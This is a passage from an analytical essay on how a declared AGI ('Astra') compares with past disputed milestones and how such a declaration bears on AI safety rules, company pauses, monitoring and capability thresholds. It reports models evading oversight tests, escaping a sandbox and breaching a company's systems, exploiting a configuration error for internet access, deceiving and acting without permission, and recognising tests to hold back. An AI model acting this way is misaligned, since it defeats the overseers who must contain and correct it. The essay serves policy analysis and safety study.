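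The AlphaFold case also suggests that researchers will move towards work that a new system makes easier. For example, if Astra makes proofs much easier to check, mathematicians may attempt more problems where checking was the obstacle. As with AlphaFold, it would be hard to separate the effect of the tool from that of the announcement, so the table omits this prediction.

CASP best supports the prediction that a judge helps settle a dispute when both sides agree to accept its ruling. The 1997 definition of ignition also supports it. DARPA's support for Microsoft's qubit does not count against it, because the critics never agreed to accept DARPA's ruling. The chess match is a harder case, since it had officials and an obvious pass mark, but Kasparov still suspected human help. A judge therefore also needs access to the system's records.

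ARC Prize was the closest thing to a judge in September 2026, but it and OpenAI never agreed that its test would decide whether Astra was AGI. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That is consistent with ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a ruling that Astra was AGI.

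Price suggested judging cold fusion differently, by offering a prize for the first reliable replication. The Fredkin Prize did roughly this for chess. A similar prize for AGI might use the ten tasks that Marcus and Brundage proposed, if at least one major company accepted them before testing its model.

### What ten famous cases can support

Ten cases would be weak evidence even if they all agreed. A pattern that holds only 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of appearing in all ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). None of the patterns here holds in all ten cases, and some of the cases are related. DeepMind was behind both AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and may be good at choosing contests it can win.

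All ten cases are also famous, so they may make disputes look more common than they are. Suppose engineers announce 100 milestones, specialists accept 80 of them within a month, and historians write about ten of the other 20. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that milestone claims nearly always start long arguments, even though specialists quickly accepted four out of five.

Quiet successes of this sort seem to be common. *Worth Reading* (2020), a post on a computer networking blog, summarises Michael Mullany's review of 20 years of "hype cycles", the consulting firm Gartner's charts of fashionable technologies. Mullany found that major technologies went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream, and that others made progress when nobody was paying attention.

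The AGI claim is already famous and disputed, so famous disputes are the right comparison for how the argument will go. They are a poor guide to how often claims turn out to be true, and they may exaggerate the consequences because people forget the announcements that led to nothing.

Studies of hype have similar problems. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jeffrey Funk uses economic data to argue that many widely promoted technologies are overhyped, and says the costs include record losses at start-ups. He blames the hype on online news and the professional incentives of people who promote innovation. His account supports the idea that people can invest before the evidence is in, but he too studied heavily promoted technologies. The encyclopedia article *Gartner hype cycle* quotes a 2024 analysis by *The Economist*, which estimated that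 perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. This is a good reason not to predict a crash and recovery after an AGI declaration.

The most systematic evidence concerns technical progress rather than disputes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by 2 a year and reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

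Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had a clear jump of a century or more. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump, so these shares are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Nuclear weapons increased the energy of explosives for their weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. The ratings came from a Swedish association that tested programs itself, so they presumably leave out Deep Blue. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, did not produce a ten-year jump either.

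So a famous date can fall in the middle of fairly smooth progress. The chess date is precise because people had agreed to care about one opponent. Without such an agreement, people have no reason to choose one year over the next when progress is smooth, which supports the prediction about dates. AI Impacts did not study how people argued about any of these advances, and nobody seems to have compiled a comparable list of disputed claims.

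Hindsight is harder to correct for than the choice of cases. The table lists Dolly as a dispute about fact that replication settled, but in January 1998 a careful reader could have classed it with cold fusion on the same evidence. In November 2019, Google's claim might have been recorded as a success with one unproven objection from a competitor. The choice of "main dispute" also affects the time to closure. The Deep Blue dispute took a few years to close if the question is whether the match was fair, but it never closes if the question is what chess proves.

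In a fairer test, two people would fill in the table separately, using only documents from the first month after each claim. If they often disagreed about the kind of dispute, the patterns above would depend heavily on knowing how the disputes ended. The best test would be to publish predictions before the next company claims AGI, with the same deadlines, and have somebody else score them.

### Whether AGI is a different kind of milestone

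One reason to distrust the comparison with past milestones is that AGI is supposed to be general, while chess, protein shapes and ignition each had a number that specialists cared about. According to ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 tests four abilities: exploring, working out how an environment behaves, working out the goal, and planning. Those are broad for a benchmark but still a small part of what people do.

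Even for a single ability, the measured level depends on how reliable the system must be. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 could work alone on tasks for about 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80% of the time. An employer who can easily check the work might accept a 50% success rate, but a hospital would not accept even 80%.

AGI's generality may not make disputes over it so different from earlier ones. A claim about AGI combines narrower claims about programming, research, office work and so on, which people can test separately. "Life" was also a vague and general word in 2010, and biologists kept studying the synthetic cell without agreeing on what "life" meant.

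AI also keeps improving while people argue about it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded games to see why models were scoring below 1%. A few months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. Part of such a leap can come from the way a test combines skills. Suppose a game requires ten correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 60% of the time finishes 0.6% of games, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time finishes 60%. The second model is clearly better, but the hundredfold difference in games finished exaggerates how much better it is.

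Chess programs and classical simulations also improved during the disputes involving them, but over years rather than months. Faster progress should shorten arguments about whether AI can do a particular task. It won't shorten arguments like Searle's about consciousness, because test scores can't settle them.

The prediction about dates could still fail if progress is rapid. Nobody disputes the year nuclear weapons arrived. If one AI system suddenly did most jobs well, researchers might agree on its release date whatever definition they had preferred before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments for expecting such a jump. One is that human ancestors seem to have gained enormously from a modest evolutionary change in intelligence. But evolution does not appear to have been selecting for the things people now excel at, so its slow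 earlier progress on them is weak evidence about AI, which developers improve on purpose. Another argument is that much more hardware might bring outsized gains. If it did, though, developers would probably already be using huge amounts by the time they neared AGI, and Astra's training on more than 100,000 processors suggests that they are. These replies make a sudden jump less likely but don't rule it out.

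The most serious difference is that AGI could influence the argument about itself. Deep Blue couldn't hide its logs, and a protein can't behave differently because someone is measuring it. Axios reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI called the decline serious. Axios also notes that OpenAI said in July that models in testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system that recognised a test could do badly on purpose to seem harmless, or behave well only while people were watching. Independent judges would then need access to the model's internal workings as well as its answers, and a pass mark agreed beforehand would be less reliable than it was at CASP.

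More capable systems could also write the objections and the replies, design the next benchmark, and advise the officials who decide what to do. For now, people make those decisions, and AI systems are uneven at practical management. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

The predictions about critics, money, rules and attention mostly depend on how journalists, investors, legislators and researchers behave. A better model doesn't immediately change that behavior, so these predictions should hold for the first months or years after a declaration. The predictions about a common date and an agreed judge depend more on the system itself, so they are the most likely to fail if AI progress becomes much more abrupt or if models learn to manipulate their tests.

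## How a declaration could redirect work on AI safety

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called a declaration of AGI "not an actionable event". They argued that it would give nobody working on safety a reason to do anything differently. The months around Brockman's "AGI era" remark partly test this claim, because OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safety work a great deal and published their reasons.

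### The case that a declaration changes nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and the bomb affected the war at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have effects.

They expect slow effects because businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise before a new technology makes much difference. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. A system that passed some threshold would still face all of these delays.

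Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, and power is its ability to change the world. Proving a theorem takes capability, while ordering materials or directing an experiment also takes power, which people can grant or withhold. They therefore reject the idea that control becomes impossible once AI reaches some level of capability.

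They also think definitions of AGI have a built-in problem. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. They conclude that people could only recognise AGI in retrospect.

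Events in 2026 somewhat weakened the distinction between capability and power. In September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access that nobody had meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that OpenAI had built the environment badly and should fix it. But a more capable model finds more of the mistakes, so the builders have to meet a higher standard as capability rises. This makes specific abilities, such as finding security flaws, important for safety, whether or not anyone calls the model AGI.

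Aguilera Briones disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that whoever defines AGI can change funding, rules and research. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly say how people should respond to a declaration, while Aguilera Briones predicts how they will respond. Utah's spending on cold fusion shows that a claim can attract funding without justifying it. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that AI companies have "enormous incentives" to declare AGI.

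A declaration could affect safety work formally, through a rule that refers to AGI, or informally, by changing what people choose to do.

### What the rules respond to

Of the main documents that govern safety at the leading American companies, only OpenAI's Charter has a promise that depends on AGI.

| Document | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival |
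| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A "High" or "Critical" ability in a named area of risk | Safeguards before release or, for "Critical", during development too |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 training operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports, and a published safety framework from large companies |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports |
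| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. A rival should meet that condition before it declares AGI, so the declaration would come too late to matter. OpenAI's own declaration could not trigger the promise either, because the promise is about rivals. If Google declared AGI tomorrow, OpenAI could still say that Google was wrong or was not safety-conscious enough, because the Charter names no outside judge. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are about level, as they were by November 2026. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on it.

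OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more specific. OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" ability requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Other AI companies have similar policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features they share. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

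California's law uses computing power and revenue as thresholds, and the EU's uses computing power, which are easier to check. According to TensorFeed's summary, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts both laws' definitions of the models they cover, so the company now uses legal thresholds as well as its own.

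A common rule of thumb helps to show how large these numbers are. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

This is nine times the European threshold but slightly below California's.

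But computing power is becoming a worse guide to ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. A company that has trained one larger model still has duties under SB 53, but the duties for each new frontier model may not apply to a stronger model trained with less computing power.

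None of these laws would have imposed a new duty if OpenAI had formally declared AGI on 3 September. Like the cloning rules, they covered things that officials could identify. A declaration would also have had no effect under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, because the companies had removed its AGI trigger in April.

### Why the companies slowed down

The informal effect is harder to judge, but the dates help.

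| 2026 | What happened | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses research work in which models could run code or reach the internet | A security incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of Astra | Tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | A July security incident and the Astra tests |
| 3 September | Brockman speaks of the "AGI era" | |
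| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model got limited internet access |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has cancelled October's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its new safety rules | Isolated computing environments alone had failed to contain its models |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A higher standard for security and alignment |

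OpenAI paused some research in July, immediately after a security incident, and slowed the development of Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before Brockman's remark. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own framework required the slowdown. OpenAI said at the time that it could not "rule out" a Critical rating. That standard requires less evidence than proving that Astra deserved the rating, so the safeguards started while the testers were still unsure.

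OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause, which covered reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wanted stronger evidence that its models would behave as intended, and better ways to contain them if they did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

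The pause in September came 17 days after Brockman spoke, so the declaration could in principle have contributed. But two accounts of the immediate cause, which differ slightly, both involve incidents rather than AGI. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents from the summer. According to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI said in November that the pause had begun on 20 September, after the model got internet access.

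OpenAI seems to have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than its predecessors, but also more likely to act without permission. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions.

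Anthropic's delay is the hardest to attribute to incidents. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident caused it. Anthropic wanted better protection for the files that contain its models and better alignment before it trained the next generation. The company was apparently influenced more by the abilities it expected in the next model than by what anyone called the current ones.

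Companies choose which reasons to publish. A company might prefer to cite safety when it is short of computing power, or to avoid admitting that a rival's publicity had influenced it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was short enough of computing power to stop new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But the stated reasons fit the dates, and several were embarrassing. A company inventing an excuse would probably not choose one that showed it had lost control of its own software.

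Astra's abilities also led to much of both the talk of AGI and the caution. Brockman celebrated them, while the security staff worried about them. Siddiqui lists Astra's launch among the things that had increased public unease, along with warnings from former researchers, resignations and security disclosures. The dates from September onwards therefore don't show by themselves that the talk led to the caution. Internal messages citing Brockman's remark as a reason to pause would change this assessment, but none are public.

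### More testing and security

Testing and security gained the most in 2026. Brockman told Stratechery before Astra's launch that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. They used Astra to look for weaknesses and help fix them. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had already described a shift of resources towards safety in August. These moves came before the "AGI era".

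Monitoring takes a lot of computing power too. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the computing used for the work being monitored. If a company used 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to run models it had to monitor, monitoring would need about 800 more chips, or 8% of the company's total.

By November, OpenAI was training its research models without live internet access, and it had teams of models try to break out of their isolated environments. It could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes some of the test findings, including new routes to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably approve of most of these measures, since they limit a system's power regardless of its capability.

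A declaration could still make customers and officials ask for reassurance, which would push effort toward tests and security measures because these are easy to show them. But there is little sign of this in 2026, since the incidents had already created plenty of demand.

### Whether long-term alignment loses out

Testing new releases and other work on today's models could draw researchers away from the harder problem of ensuring that systems far more capable than humans reliably do what people intend. A declaration of AGI could draw away more of them if managers concluded that AGI had arrived and that it was too late for long-term research.

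In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team for long-term safety research, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

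The pledge would have been less generous than it sounded even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", so the amount would not have grown with the company. If a company with 100,000 chips promises 20% of them to safety and has two million chips four years later, the promised 20,000 are only 1% of the total.

There is no clear evidence so far that the 2026 changes reduced long-term research. OpenAI said in August that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research and would move safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that, according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Neither company's statement shows how much of this work concerns systems beyond the next model.

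Public data on staffing are also limited. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them on technical research. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was about 400, which implies growth of roughly 40% a year before Brockman said anything about an AGI era. The 2025 count is more than a year old and depends on judgments about who is working on safety.

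Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much AI research AI itself does, and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. If several companies reported such figures every quarter, outsiders, who now mostly have to rely on announcements, could see whether the share of computing power going to safety changed after a declaration.

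### Complacency and lost credibility

If people expect AGI to be dangerous and nothing dramatic follows a declaration, they may decide that the warnings were wrong. They would usually be drawing too strong a conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is dangerous and that, if it is, there is a 10% chance of a visible disaster in the first three months. After three quiet months, the probability that it is dangerous should be:

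(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.47

So the quiet period should lower the estimate by only three percentage points. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that effects take decades, we should expect early calm even from a technology that later proves harmful.

The autumn of 2026 was not quiet, so it was a poor test of this. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Condon reported that Trump considered fears about AI overblown. But his stated concern was keeping America's lead over China, and he did not argue that AGI had arrived harmlessly.

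Lost credibility is a more immediate danger for OpenAI. In September its president announced a new era at a product launch, and within weeks its safety staff said that a newer model was not fit for release. People who dismissed the first statement as marketing might dismiss the second too. Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to attract attention, and Siddiqui's headline mocked the company's promises. Jackson argued, fairly persuasively, that OpenAI had little reason to invent a safety problem because investors were already reacting badly to talk of such problems.

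The damage could last, as it seems to have after Google's first supremacy claim. The greatest harm to AI safety would come if officials ignored a sound warning because the company issuing it had exaggerated before. No survey has yet measured whether Brockman's remark had this effect.

### Racing

A declaration could also make rivals hurry. A company that believes a competitor has AGI may skip some testing for fear of losing customers and staff. OpenAI's Charter gave almost the same concern, that a race would leave too little time for safety precautions, as the reason for its promise to stop competing.

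AI companies were under commercial pressure in 2026. Jackson reported that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson also worried that companies further behind would ignore safety concerns to catch up. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the same pressure existed before September, and a good product can create it without any mention of AGI.

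The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic responded by calling for everyone to slow down. Siddiqui wrote that Sam Altman had discussed a coordinated pause with staff by 11 September, eight days after the launch. This is some evidence that a claim of AGI does not simply speed up a race, but the delays were short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Anthropic's steps but argued that making the risk very small would take many years.

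### Public money

Governments might respond to a declaration by funding independent safety research. The best precedent suggests they do this more reliably when somebody reserves the money in advance. In 1988 James Watson, the new head of the American effort to read the human genome, said about 3% of its budget should go to studying the ethical and social consequences. The programme began in 1990, and in 1993 Congress required the National Institutes of Health to spend at least 5% of its genome budget on these studies. The scientists did not announce their first draft of the genome until June 2000, so the announcement cannot have caused the funding.

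This arrangement avoided the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge because a law required the ethics budget to grow with the genome budget. The money paid for research on questions such as privacy and discrimination by insurers. A fixed share guarantees that people will study a problem, but officials can still ignore the findings. The ethics researchers had no power to make policy, and Congress did not pass its main law against genetic discrimination until 2008.

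Some public money for AI safety also came before the talk of an AGI era. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The clearest government response after Brockman's remark was an agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. In his report, Condon links the agreement to concern about AI incidents and mentions no new fund.

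### Tying duties to measured abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of AI that repeatedly improves itself with little human help. They note that a system might do this without being AGI, or be AGI without doing it. Their position is therefore compatible with duties that begin when a system shows a particular ability.

Several proposals would create such duties. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that companies should be required to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI admits that AI cannot yet meet those industries' standard. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing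 the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. People often express this loss as perplexity. If a model gives three correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A company would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until it could monitor and understand its models well enough.

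One advantage of perplexity is that companies already calculate it. But Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in ability. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use, since any model does better on some kinds of writing than others. OpenAI suggests using other tests as well, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a company would pass the safety check.

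Direct tests of ability avoid some of these problems, but they are getting harder to run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports this as one of its main findings. One obvious difficulty is the amount of expert time required. If a test has 50 tasks that each take an expert a week, and three experts try each one, the human baseline alone takes 150 weeks of work. The models may have improved by the time it is ready.

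Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Jackson describes a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets that it said were real. If each test detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time, two independent tests would both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if the model recognises tests and holds back, the two will tend to fail together, and the second adds little.

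Independent evaluators can solve this only if they can publish enough for others to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the removal leaves readers in much the same position as the physicists who can't see why DARPA supported Microsoft's qubit. METR at least disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing.

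Someone also has to enforce the result. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice. Jackson thought cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably right but that a private company should not have made the decision. A law could give the decision to a regulator, which would need to employ staff who understood the tests and have access to models before their release.

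Lifland objects that even a good American law would not bind Chinese developers, and that the American lead is far too short to allow the years of slower work the problem may need. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.
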